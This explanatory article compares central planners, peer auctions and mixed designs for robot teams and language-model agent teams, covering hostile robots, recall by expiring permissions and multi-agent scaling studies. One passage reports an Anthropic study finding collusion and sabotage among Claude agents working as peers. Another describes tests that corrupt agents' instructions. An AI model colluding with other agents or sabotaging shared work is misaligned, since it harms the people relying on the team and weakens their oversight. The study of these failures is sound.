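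Zakir and colleagues replaced the filter with a vote. About every eight minutes, each robot lists the teammates it suspects, using a private test that hostile robots can't read in advance. The swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists. A newcomer may vote only after it has submitted a set number of valid estimates.

The swarm removed fewer honest robots when it required ten valid estimates instead of one. It still removed some, partly because the white tiles lay in clusters and honest robots saw different parts of the floor. Hostile robots that told only small lies were harder to identify, and in one experiment they still made up about a third of the swarm.

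These robots were estimating a common number rather than dividing tasks. A ledger for task allocation could require a deposit with each claim, which the robot would forfeit if it didn't do the task, but a teammate would still have to check whether the task was done. The ledger also has the same limits as other replicated records when the network splits.

### One planner to guard, or many robots

A captured planner can send every robot to the wrong place, which could reduce the score to 0 in the running example, and one hostile bidder can do the same to an unprotected auction. If an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of taking over any given machine, including the planner, the chance of taking over at least one of 20 bidding robots is 18 per cent. The planner can also be kept in a locked room, while the robots have to work where an attacker can reach them.

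Hostile robots can also send false information to a central planner. In *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*, Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) simulated a central dispatcher for 35 honest vehicles, using records of taxi demand in San Francisco. Hostile vehicles reported false positions to attract passengers and then didn't collect them. One such vehicle was enough to make the fleet's costs keep rising. Planning further ahead could give worse results than a simpler method, because the dispatcher's forecasts assumed that the hostile vehicles would collect their passengers.

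The dispatcher had an advantage because it received every vehicle's reports and results. Francos and colleagues had it check the satellite positioning signals for signs of falsification and keep a record of completed pickups, expired requests and reassignments. The signal check caught large falsifications sooner, but the work record also exposed vehicles whose false positions were close to their true ones. In the experiments, the work record alone never led to the removal of an honest vehicle, and using both checks gave the lowest costs.

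The operator must also count the requests that expire. An earlier paper, *Operational Reliability of Deadline-Constrained Task Assignment* (Francos, Garces and colleagues, 2025), shows that the number of waiting requests can look stable while the fleet keeps failing passengers. If ten requests arrive each minute and each expires after ten minutes, at most about 100 are waiting at any time, even if no vehicle collects anyone.

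Members of a decentralised team can keep similar records, but each sees only part of a teammate's work. A hostile robot could break one promise to each neighbour before anyone had enough evidence to exclude it. Sharing signed reports would help, but it would require more messages and risk false accusations.

A captured planner is harder to detect from within the system than a captured robot, because the planner itself does the checking. Backups that vote using Paxos or Raft don't solve this, because those protocols assume that replicas may stop but never send false messages. Surviving one captured replica on an ordinary network takes four replicas and a Byzantine protocol. Four guarded computers can vote with far fewer messages than 100 robots would need, but a robot that can't reach them still gets no new orders.

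## Can central planning and peer-to-peer allocation be combined?

A team can plan centrally while its links hold and let the robots carry on by themselves when they don't. In the running example, suppose B plans for every robot it can reach, and any robot out of its reach goes to its own best task. This mixed design does at least as well as either pure design, whichever links fail before the start:

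| Links lost | Auction | Planner on B | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| B–C | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| A–B | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 9 | 16 |

For example, when A loses its link, B's plan for itself and C is worth 15 points. A also goes to task 1, which it does better than B, so the total rises to 16.

Combining central planning with peer-to-peer allocation has drawbacks. The robots need software for both, and a group that changes the plan while out of contact has a different plan from the planner's when it regains contact. How much trouble this causes depends on how the planner and the robots share the work, which they can do in four main ways.

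### A central plan with local repair

In the simplest arrangement, the planner makes the first plan and the robots repair it. *GLocal* (Frasheri, Miloradović and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of this for robot breakdowns. When a robot fails, the others list its unfinished tasks. For each task, one robot broadcasts a request for help and waits up to five seconds for replies. It gives the task to a robot with the right equipment, preferring one that is close to the task or already has another task nearby. If any task cannot be assigned this way, the robots ask the planner for a new plan covering all the unfinished work.

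The tests compared GLocal with a planner that replanned everything after each breakdown. They used 10 simulated robots, 50 to 150 tasks and up to three breakdowns, with 30 runs of each case. GLocal had the shorter median finishing time in every case with a breakdown, and the robots made 67 to 88 per cent of the repairs without the planner.

The test conditions favoured local repair, though. All the robots dropped their tasks and stood idle while the planner worked, and the mission clock kept running, but the clock was stopped while the robots negotiated. A planner that let the healthy robots continue their old tasks would have lost much less time. The robots could also communicate at any distance, so the tests didn't cover lost contact.

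A group that loses the planner can still use the first part of the method. It keeps the last orders it received and repairs them as far as its own members can. Any task that none of them can do has to wait.

Reconnection is harder, because both sides may have valid plans that don't fit together. Suppose the planner assigns robot A to place X and robot B to place Y, while the robots' own repair swaps the two. If the team keeps the newer entry for each place, it may take X's entry from the planner and Y's from the robots, which gives A both places and B none. Merging in stages is safer. The two sides first exchange lists of completed tasks, then let robots finish what they have started, and then replan all remaining tasks as one problem.

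*Distributed Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Communication-Limited Environments* (Chen, 2024) describes the simpler rule that CSIRO's robots used in the Louisville mine, under which the more recent update overrides the older one. That rule is quick, but the newer plan isn't always better. It works best when the robots keep bidding afterwards, as CSIRO's did, because B can then win back one of the places.

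### Planning during contact windows

Some robots know in advance when they will next have contact with the planner. At each contact, the planner can collect their updates and send instructions that last until the next one.

*Semi-Decentralized Multi-Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Under Communication Constraints* (Kim, Al-Husseini and colleagues, 2026) studied this with pairs of satellites on course to pass too close to each other. The problem is common. SpaceX reported more than 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres by Starlink satellites in the year to May 2026. In the study, the two satellites have different operators and can receive information about each other only through ground stations.

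In the 24 hours before closest approach, each satellite can speed up or slow down by half a metre per second, or wait. The aim is to pass 4 to 7 kilometres apart, since a closer pass is risky and a wider one takes the satellites further off course than necessary. Kim and colleagues simulated 52 such encounters, known as conjunctions, 200 times each. They compared sharing information at every decision, sharing it only after both satellites had passed a ground station, and never sharing it after the first warning.

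| | Every decision (central) | After ground contacts (mixed) | Never again (decentralised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of exchanges | 27.2 | 19.4 | 0 |
| Runs ending 4 to 7 km apart | 60% | 61% | 28% |
| Average final distance | 6.95 km | 6.95 km | 7.94 km |

The mixed arrangement performed as well as the central one with over a quarter fewer exchanges. No run under any of the three arrangements brought the satellites within a kilometre of each other, but under full decentralisation, without news, they often moved further apart than they needed to. The fully decentralised satellites still did slightly better than simple rules resembling those that operators use today, which reached the target range in 17 to 25 per cent of runs.

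In two of the encounters, Kim and colleagues also removed exchanges one at a time to find out which mattered. Many early exchanges made no difference, while those close to the manoeuvre were essential. A team with few chances to communicate should therefore save them for just before a decision that is hard to reverse.

The satellites were not very isolated, however. An average of 19.4 exchanges in 24 hours is one every 74 minutes, and the simulation had no missed contacts or transmission delays. "Decentralised" also has a narrow meaning here. In all three arrangements, one computation produced the instructions for both satellites before the encounter. The study therefore tested joint planning with different amounts of new information, and did not test bargaining between peers.

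Joint instructions make reconnection easy. Each satellite carries a table that gives an action for every situation it may face. When the two satellites exchange information, they correct their estimates of the situation and keep using the same tables, so they have no conflicting plans to merge.

A ground team can rarely prepare for every situation, but it can prevent conflicts between robots by dividing the work in advance. In *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025), a central planner groups the tasks into clusters and assigns each robot to a cluster, and the robot then chooses its own tasks from that cluster. If each cluster has only one robot, no two robots can claim the same task while out of contact. But if a robot breaks down, the remaining tasks in its cluster must wait until the next contact.

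Chen reverses the order in another design. The robots first hold an auction, and a base station then improves the result. If the robots get no reply from the base station, they keep the auction's plan. In simulated underwater missions with fewer than 20 robots and 50 tasks, this shortened the mission compared with existing auction methods. The gain depended on the auction's plan, because the base station's search started from that plan and could get stuck near it.

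Teams without a timetable can create their own windows. *CoCoPlan* describes earlier work in which the whole team reconnects at regular intervals.

### Leaders for as long as a group lasts

Any well-placed robot can also act as the planner. In *Opportunistic Optimization for Market-Based Multirobot Control* (Dias and Stentz, 2002), robots trade tasks in a market, and a leader occasionally collects the tasks of a small group and redistributes them more profitably. This lowered the team's total cost in tests on a version of the travelling salesman problem.

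In the running example, trading in pairs gets stuck at 19 points. If B acts as leader and gathers all three tasks, it can reassign every robot at once and reach 23. When the group breaks up, each robot keeps its new task and returns to ordinary trading. Dias and Stentz (2002) suggest in *Enhanced Negotiation and Opportunistic Optimization for Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* that a leader can also carry offers between groups that are out of contact with each other.

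NASA's CADRE rovers always have a leader. Every ten seconds, the three rovers and their base station hold an election that favours the agent with the most power and heat to spare. Another agent, the "designated survivor", keeps a copy of the leader's information. For exploration, the leader divides the unknown ground into one area per rover, and each rover plans its own route through its area.

*Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* explains why one leader plans for the team instead of every rover planning from shared data. Rocks and disturbed soil may block radio messages, and rovers with different data could then work against each other in ways that are hard to diagnose. If a single leader has stale data, its plan may be poor, but the rovers won't be following conflicting plans. A rover can also refuse an order if its own battery or temperature readings show that the order is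 unsafe.

The design still needs a working link, however slow, between the leader and each rover. It is also unproven on the Moon. The mission carrying the rovers was planned for launch in late 2026 (Kanjumba, 2026, *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*) and had not launched by mid-November (Jspace News, 2026, *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3*).

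When a team with temporary leaders splits, each group can choose a leader and plan for itself. In *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025), each group also predicts the other groups' plans from the information it believes they have. Good predictions reduce duplicated work, but they depend on each group guessing correctly what the others know.

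When the parts of a team reconnect, one robot has to combine what they know. In *Hastily Formed Knowledge Networks and Distributed Situation Awareness for Collaborative Robotics* (2021), the robots elect this "merge master". Each votes for its previous choice if that robot is still connected, and otherwise for the robot it has been connected to longest. After a tie, they vote at random until one candidate wins. Two robots choosing between two candidates would need two random rounds on average. The winner still has to turn the combined information into a single plan.

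### A plan that peers can outbid

A planner can also join the robots' auction and enter its plan as bids. In the running example, robot A would normally win task 1 with 10 points against B's 9. To get the 23-point plan, the planner can raise B's bid to 11. Robot A can't beat that, so it takes task 2, and C takes task 3.

The robots can still react to changes. Suppose B then meets the obstacle described earlier, which cuts its score for task 1 to 3. B replaces its raised bid with an honest one. If all three robots choose again, A moves to task 1, C to task 2 and B to task 3. The team earns 10 + 6 + 3 = 19 points, the most it now can, instead of the 17 it would get by following the planner's original orders.

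This pattern needs no special procedure for lost contact. If the raised bid never reaches A, A bids as usual. When they reconnect, the robots compare tables under the ordinary auction rules. But a raised bid can outlast the reason for it and keep a better robot away from the task, so it should expire unless the planner renews it.

### Bidding on another robot's behalf

People can steer an auction in the same way. *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative* (Guillet, Grand and colleagues, 2025) extends CBBA so that one agent can bid on behalf of another. Each bid carries the priority level of whoever made it. If a robot and a human operator both enter a bid for that robot on the same task, the operator's bid is used.

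In one example, a ground robot wins the job of taking medical supplies to earthquake survivors with a bid of 10, against 8 and 6 from two drones. The operator knows that the building is unstable and that a power line lies across the ground robot's route. The operator can give the job to a particular drone by entering a bid of 11 for it, or can multiply both drones' bids by ten, to 80 and 60, which rules out the ground robot but lets the auction choose between the drones. The operator needs to contact only one robot, because the auction passes the new bids on to the others.

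Guillet and colleagues tested this method, called I-CBBA, in 880 simulated runs with 4 robots and 50 tasks. A robot visiting a place could discover a further job that only some robots had the skill to do. A simulated operator knew about these jobs in advance and bid on behalf of suitable robots, on anywhere from none to all of the tasks.

With the operator involved in every task, the total delay between discovering tasks and completing them fell by 24 to 30 per cent in three of the four mixes of jobs. In the fourth, 39 of the 40 further jobs needed the same skill, and plain CBBA had 17 per cent less delay. The operator's bids had steered nearly all the work to the robot that could do those jobs and left its teammates with little to do, which shows that good information about each task can still produce a bad plan for the team.

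The operator in these tests was always right and never lost contact, which can't be guaranteed with a real operator. The robots also sent more messages when the operator stepped in, and the messages are longer. For 8 robots and 35 tasks, I-CBBA adds two tables of 280 numbers each to the 78 numbers in a CBBA message, unless the robots send only the changes.

If contact fails, the operator's last bid stays in force because the robots don't have the priority to replace it. In the running example, B couldn't lower its bid of 11 after meeting the obstacle, so the team would stay at 17 points. An expiry time would fix this, but it would also cancel some instructions that the operator still wanted.

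CSIRO's operator had similar powers in the mine. The base station kept the same task list as the robots but did not bid on tasks. The operator could assign or cancel tasks, or raise the priority of a whole area. According to Chen's figures, only one of the four ground robots spent most of its time on tasks that the operator hadn't influenced, so a team that can allocate its own tasks may still receive a lot of human direction.

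### Calling the team back

Stopping a team is a harder test of human control than steering it. Without a central planner, robots can pass a recall order from neighbour to neighbour. The order is simpler to spread than a bid because a robot doesn't have to compare it with anything. In a line of ten robots with working links, an order from one end reaches the other in nine hops. If neighbours meet only every ten minutes, this can take an hour and a half.

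The operator should number and sign such orders. The numbers let a robot tell a new order from an old one that is still circulating, and the signature stops a hostile robot from recalling the team or cancelling a recall.

Even then, the operator can't be sure that the whole team has stopped, because acknowledgements can get lost too. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* notes that no exchange of messages can guarantee coordination if any message may be lost. When one CADRE rover stops during a drive in formation, the leader has to tell the others to stop. The designers cut that message to a single task number to make it more likely to get through, and accept that the rovers may act at different times if it arrives late.

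An operator can recall robots without having to reach them if their permission to work expires unless renewed. Suppose the operator renews every robot's permission once a minute, and each renewal lasts ten minutes from when it is issued. To recall the team, the operator stops sending renewals, and within ten minutes every robot stops working, including those out of contact. If each renewal has a 20 per cent chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of a robot missing ten in a row is about one in ten million. However, a robot that loses contact behind a hill for 15 minutes will always stop, even if the operator has not recalled it.

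CADRE has a hard limit of this kind. A timer that the autonomy software can't control shuts down all the agents at 25 and 55 minutes past each hour, so they never work for more than 25 minutes at a time. The timer enforces a cycle of waking and sleeping and also limits how long a mistake can continue. The planner has to end each drive and save its data before the power goes off.

Stopping isn't always the right default. A drone over water has to fly somewhere, and a rover that stops in a tunnel may block the others. Returning to a place with known radio coverage is often a good default because the robot can collect new orders there, but it needs enough battery for the trip. CSIRO's operator could set a limit on time out of contact and an end-of-mission curfew, which the robots used to decide when to bring their data back.

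### Keeping a record of decisions

After an accident, investigators will want to know who sent a robot to a particular place. A central planner can keep one log of its reports and orders. In an auction without an auctioneer, each robot keeps its own log, and the logs can differ. In the running example, C followed the rules, but after the first round its table still listed B instead of A as the winner of task 1, so an investigator with only C's log would blame the wrong robot.

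CSIRO's base station received the shared task list, including the winning bid, the winning robot and the time of the last update. This list shows the latest state but not how the team reached it. Reconstructing a decision also requires each robot to save the bids it received and the order they arrived in, because the robots' clocks may disagree. If a robot never returns, its log is lost unless a teammate has a copy. CADRE stores its planning information on at least two agents, and loses it only if all of them fail before the team can choose replacements, which takes about ten seconds.

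### How long should a team work without direction?

A team that can work without a planner can also keep working after people want it to stop. Kanjumba stresses the benefit of this independence, arguing that lunar operations won't grow into a market if people have to supervise them constantly from 384,000 kilometres away. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by contrast, describes a military swarm whose builders chose a central auction, partly to reduce network traffic and partly because it gave operators more control and let them know which robots would take a task.

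Designers can choose a point between these positions by making permissions expire, with a different duration for each kind of task. Drones that search flooded houses without contact for an hour will at worst waste some trips, while stopping them could leave survivors undiscovered. If a rescue helicopter may enter the area, the same drones should need a fresh permission every minute or two to fly at its height. A long permission makes sense where people can undo a mistake or where stopping is dangerous. A robot that has lost contact should wait if a mistake could kill someone and waiting would only cause a delay.

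## Do teams of language-model agents face the same choice?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to decide what to do next, and then acts through tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a robot's controls. When several agents share a job, one can act as lead, splitting the job into parts and assigning them to helpers. The agents can also work as peers, making proposals and settling disagreements in ordinary sentences. In a third arrangement, each agent claims its own tasks from a shared list, without a lead.

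Many of these teams run in data centres, where the links are fast and rarely fail. If two agents claim a task at once, a shared database can record one claim and reject the other, so the agents don't need rounds of bidding to avoid a conflict. The database can also hold the lead agent's notes, which makes a crashed lead easier to replace than a planner on a lost robot.

The lead is limited by how much it can read and by its judgement. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it may overlook details in a long text even when all of it fits. If 999 helpers each sent a 1,000-word report, the lead would have to read about a million words before giving its next orders. The Hungarian method, by contrast, can process a million scores without overlooking any.

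Agents in a data centre often have no table of scores. If they are all copies of one model, they are equally good at every task, so it hardly matters which copy gets which task. The harder problem is to divide the job into tasks and keep the agents from repeating or waiting for one another's work.

### Robots that plan in words

Robots do differ in their abilities. In *DynaHMRC*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (June 2026) gave each robot in a team its own language-model agent. The simulated teams combined a fixed arm, a wheeled robot with an arm, a wheeled robot without one, and a drone. They had to find objects scattered around a home and then pack them in a tray, sort them by colour or stack them into a sandwich.

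The robots first describe their abilities to one another. Each then proposes a division of the work and argues that it should lead, and they vote. If the vote is tied, they see the counts and vote again, and after a set number of rounds a separate referee model decides. During the task, each robot chooses its own actions based on what it observes, remembers and hears from teammates. The robots discuss their progress at regular intervals, and the leader updates the plan.

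Yu and colleagues call this design decentralised, but the leader keeps its role for the whole task, so it is closer to a mixture of centralised and decentralised control. The team can work without a leader, but in a version using a small model, removing the leader cut the success rate on unchanging tasks from 85 to 72 per cent.

The central rival was COHERENT, an earlier system in which one model receives every robot's observations and issues every command. These are the success rates when both systems used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o:

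| Robots | Change during the task | COHERENT | DynaHMRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 65% | 80% |
| 3 | None | 53% | 80% |
| 4 | None | 56% | 86% |
| 2 | New goal | 61% | 86% |
| 3 | New goal | 36% | 74% |
| 4 | New goal | 56% | 90% |

DynaHMRC also did better in most tests where a robot joined or dropped out. The exception was a team of four that lost its drone, where COHERENT succeeded in 52 per cent of trials and DynaHMRC in 41 per cent. The comparison did not include lost messages, so the central system's difficulties came from its reasoning, not its communication links.

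In one failed COHERENT run, three robots had to put a book, a fork and some soap in a tray within 30 steps. By step 9, the central model had wrongly counted a tube of toothpaste as one of the required objects. Once the soap was in the tray, its record showed three objects, and from step 19 to step 26 it repeatedly instructed the robots to wait or reported that the job was finished. It then instructed the fixed arm to pick up the fork, but the arm couldn't locate it, and the run reached its step limit.

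A few lines of ordinary code comparing the record with the list of required objects would have caught the error, and a central system could easily include them. A backup planner working from the same record would have missed it too. Yu and colleagues chose this example to explain their method's advantage, and also report that their own robots make similar mistakes. Some reminded teammates to do jobs that were already done, two sometimes reached for the same object, and others stood idle because they kept too strictly to their assigned roles.

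DynaHMRC also used about 1.8 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as COHERENT, averaging about 206,000 per attempt on unchanging tasks, against 117,000. Its calls to the model during the work were shorter, at 3,500 to 3,900 tokens instead of 6,700 to 7,600, but it made three or four times as many. The peers therefore used more computation as well as having a different structure. A central planner that used the extra tokens to check its own record might have closed part of the gap.

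Robots that each have their own agent still depend on a single service if every agent calls the same model over the internet. GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers, so an outage would leave all the robots unable to choose new actions. The boats off California depended on one satellite service in a similar way. Yu and colleagues also used about 30,000 examples of similar tasks to train a model small enough to run on a robot's own computer. It succeeded in 86 per cent of trials on average, compared with 77 per cent for GPT-4o in the same framework.

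On the Jetson AGX Orin, each model call took 11 to 13 seconds, about 300 times as long as a radio message takes in Lott and Honary's simulations. If every robot consulted its model before each bid, a six-round auction would last more than a minute, so a team like this has good reason to negotiate rarely even when its radios work perfectly.

### Two cars and a shared checker

Central planning performed better in a smaller test from October 2026. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Khatana, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a driving simulator with two cars. The cars had to visit two, five or nine places and return to their starting points without coming within seven metres of each other.

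In the central version, one model planned both routes. In the decentralised version, each car had its own model, and a conventional program checked the two proposed routes for collisions. If the program predicted a collision, it sent the place and time to one model, which planned a new route while the other car kept its route. This process repeated until the program predicted no collisions.

With few places to visit, the central model needed less planning time because it could take both cars into account from the start. This gap narrowed as the number of places grew. Both designs produced routes of about the same length. But the planning time for the decentralised design is an average over its two models, so it understates the total computation.

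This result is compatible with the one from *DynaHMRC*. A central model has much less to keep track of with two cars on a known road network than with several different robots searching a home. Neither experiment compares a central planner with a team that has no leader or shared checker. If the collision checker stopped, the two cars could no longer confirm that their routes were safe.

### Five ways to organise the same work

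Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, separated the effect of organisation from that of computing power by giving every design the same budget. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked independently and a final step joined their answers. In the second, a lead directed helpers who couldn't talk to one another. In the third, peers debated in rounds, each communicating with all the others. The fourth combined a lead with some discussion among helpers.

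The tests covered 260 combinations of design, task and model, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These are average success rates on five of the six sets of tasks:

| Task | One agent | Lead and helpers | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
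| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Peers scored higher than a lead in web research, where it helps to follow several trails at once. Kim and colleagues report that peers improved on a single agent by 9.2 per cent and a lead by 0.2 per cent. These gains are relative; in absolute terms, the two designs differ by less than three percentage points. With 50 to 100 questions per model, chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

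The choice between one agent and a team made a much larger difference. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. When crafting in Minecraft, a video game, each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. In a team, one agent handled the recipe, a second checked supplies that every agent could already see, and only the third did useful work.

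Each team also had to divide a fixed budget among its members and use some of it for messages. A single agent needed about 7 turns of reasoning on average, the peers 26, the team with a lead 28 and the combined design 44. The study's most robust finding was that teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks that the single agent completed more than about 45 per cent of the time. This finding may date quickly, because newer models have replaced all the ones tested, and one agent may now be able to do a task that needed a team in 2025.

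The combined design did no better than the simpler ones, and 12.4 per cent of its errors or outputs involved a coordination failure, compared with 1.8 per cent for teams with a lead and 3.2 per cent for teams of peers. Combining the designs helps robots when their links fail. Agents in a data centre seldom lose their links, so the combined design adds coordination work to protect against a failure they rarely face.

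### How a mistake spreads

A lead can check its helpers' work before using it, and peers can challenge one another, but independent agents do neither. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors caused 4.4 times as much extra work with a lead as with a single agent, 5.1 times as much in the combined design, 7.8 times as much with peers and 17.2 times as much with independent agents.

These numbers are less decisive than they look. They come from an analysis of the tokens in the agents' records, so they don't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the increase in the study was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. Once the analysis allowed for other differences, such as the amount of communication, the spread of errors had no statistically significant effect of its own on success.

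Jen-tse Huang and colleagues tested faulty agents more directly in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, first released in August 2024. They made agents unreliable by rewriting their instructions or inserting errors into their messages, then gave the teams work such as programming and translation. Teams organised as a hierarchy lost the least performance, 5.5 per cent, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 per cent for the other two structures. The agents under the lead could also talk to each other, so the result isn't evidence for a hierarchy in which they can't. The models tested are also more than two years old.

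Hierarchy helps most when the faulty agent is a helper, because the lead can reject its work. In the toothpaste case, the lead made the mistake and every robot acted on it. Peers offer some protection against a mistake like this, but less if they are copies of one model. Suppose each of three agents misreads an instruction 20 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority is wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If they all misread the same instructions, the majority is also wrong 20 per cent of the time. The Byzantine voting methods described earlier don't solve this problem, because they ensure only that honest members agree, and those members can agree on a wrong answer.

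More recent models still have trouble working as equals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of its Claude agents. Agents worked together efficiently when one could use another like a tool, sending a clear request and getting back a result. They struggled with long-lived peers that had their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Lead agents may therefore be common partly because of how today's models behave, and a model trained to negotiate could make teams without a lead more practical.

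### Teams of up to a thousand agents

Some of the largest teams of late 2026 have a lead. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which one lead and 999 helpers had to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The lead was told to split up and assign the work, and the helpers were told to ask the lead if a task was unclear. The team finished in 28.7 hours.

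The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, and they kept the proof itself in a shared file store. The lead therefore didn't have to hold the whole project in its context window. The database could handle simultaneous entries from all 1,000 agents. In this respect the team resembles a warehouse fleet more than a drone team, because every member can reach a reliable common record.

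An earlier Anthropic team proved the same theorem in August 2026 without a lead to hand out every piece. Dozens of agents used Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph linking each statement to the smaller statements needed to prove it. Any agent could split a statement into parts, and others could look up which parts were ready to work on. According to Anthropic, people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. This run took 11 days.

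The two runs don't show that a lead is faster than a shared graph, because the later team had a newer model and many more agents, and it started with 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the August proof. There is better evidence that agents need a common record. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), from the Columbia University group behind the platform, explains that early attempts without one failed because agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work.

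A shared record can also become a bottleneck. *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding* describes a team of 20 coding agents that had no hierarchy and did only as much work as two or three. The agents locked shared files while using them, but held the locks too long, did not release them or failed while holding them. A robot that claims a task and then breaks down blocks work in the same way, and a time limit on each claim would help in both cases. Replacing the locks made the system less fragile, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, because none of them was responsible for the whole result.

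The remedy was to separate planners from workers. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, arranges its agents in a tree. Planners split a goal into pieces and delegate them, and workers carry them out, so no single planner has to read everything. In a test that involved rebuilding SQLite, a widely used database program, the new team reached 80 per cent in four hours. Cursor had to pause its previous team within two hours.

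Cursor generally uses its strongest models as planners and cheaper ones as workers, but Kim and colleagues found that strong helpers mattered more than a strong lead in web research. This may be because a coding worker can carry out a precise instruction, whereas a web researcher has to judge what it finds. Cursor also reports that every mix of models it tried produced similar quality, so its choice mainly saves money.

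In other designs, such as the coding tool described in Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* (2026), a lead delegates work to helpers that also coordinate with each other. For large searches, even a simple hierarchy can be enough. Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, a lead with helpers consistently found 66 of 70 bugs hidden in a program, while a single agent found at most 27. This result doesn't show whether a hierarchy outperforms a team of peers.

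Kim and colleagues warn that once a team grows beyond three or four agents, each has too little capacity left for reasoning. By their formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns for a task that takes one agent 7. This seems hard to reconcile with teams of 1,000, but Kim and colleagues held the number of tokens for the whole team fixed, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. The proof by 1,000 agents used about 2 billion tokens, or 2 million per agent, and its parts were large enough for an agent to work on one for a long time without consulting anyone.

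Even with a larger budget, adding agents eventually becomes inefficient. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured the tokens each agent used in building applications and found that this number was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination took up a growing share of the tokens. Token use doesn't measure speed, so a developer in a hurry may still want more than eight agents.

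The proof also had a safeguard that few other tasks have. Lean rejects an invalid step no matter which agent wrote it or what the lead believes, so a mistaken lead could waste the helpers' time but couldn't get a false proof accepted. The collision checker provided a similar safeguard for the two cars. A team writing a market report can't check most of its claims this way, and if the lead misunderstands the question, all the helpers may spend their time answering the wrong one.
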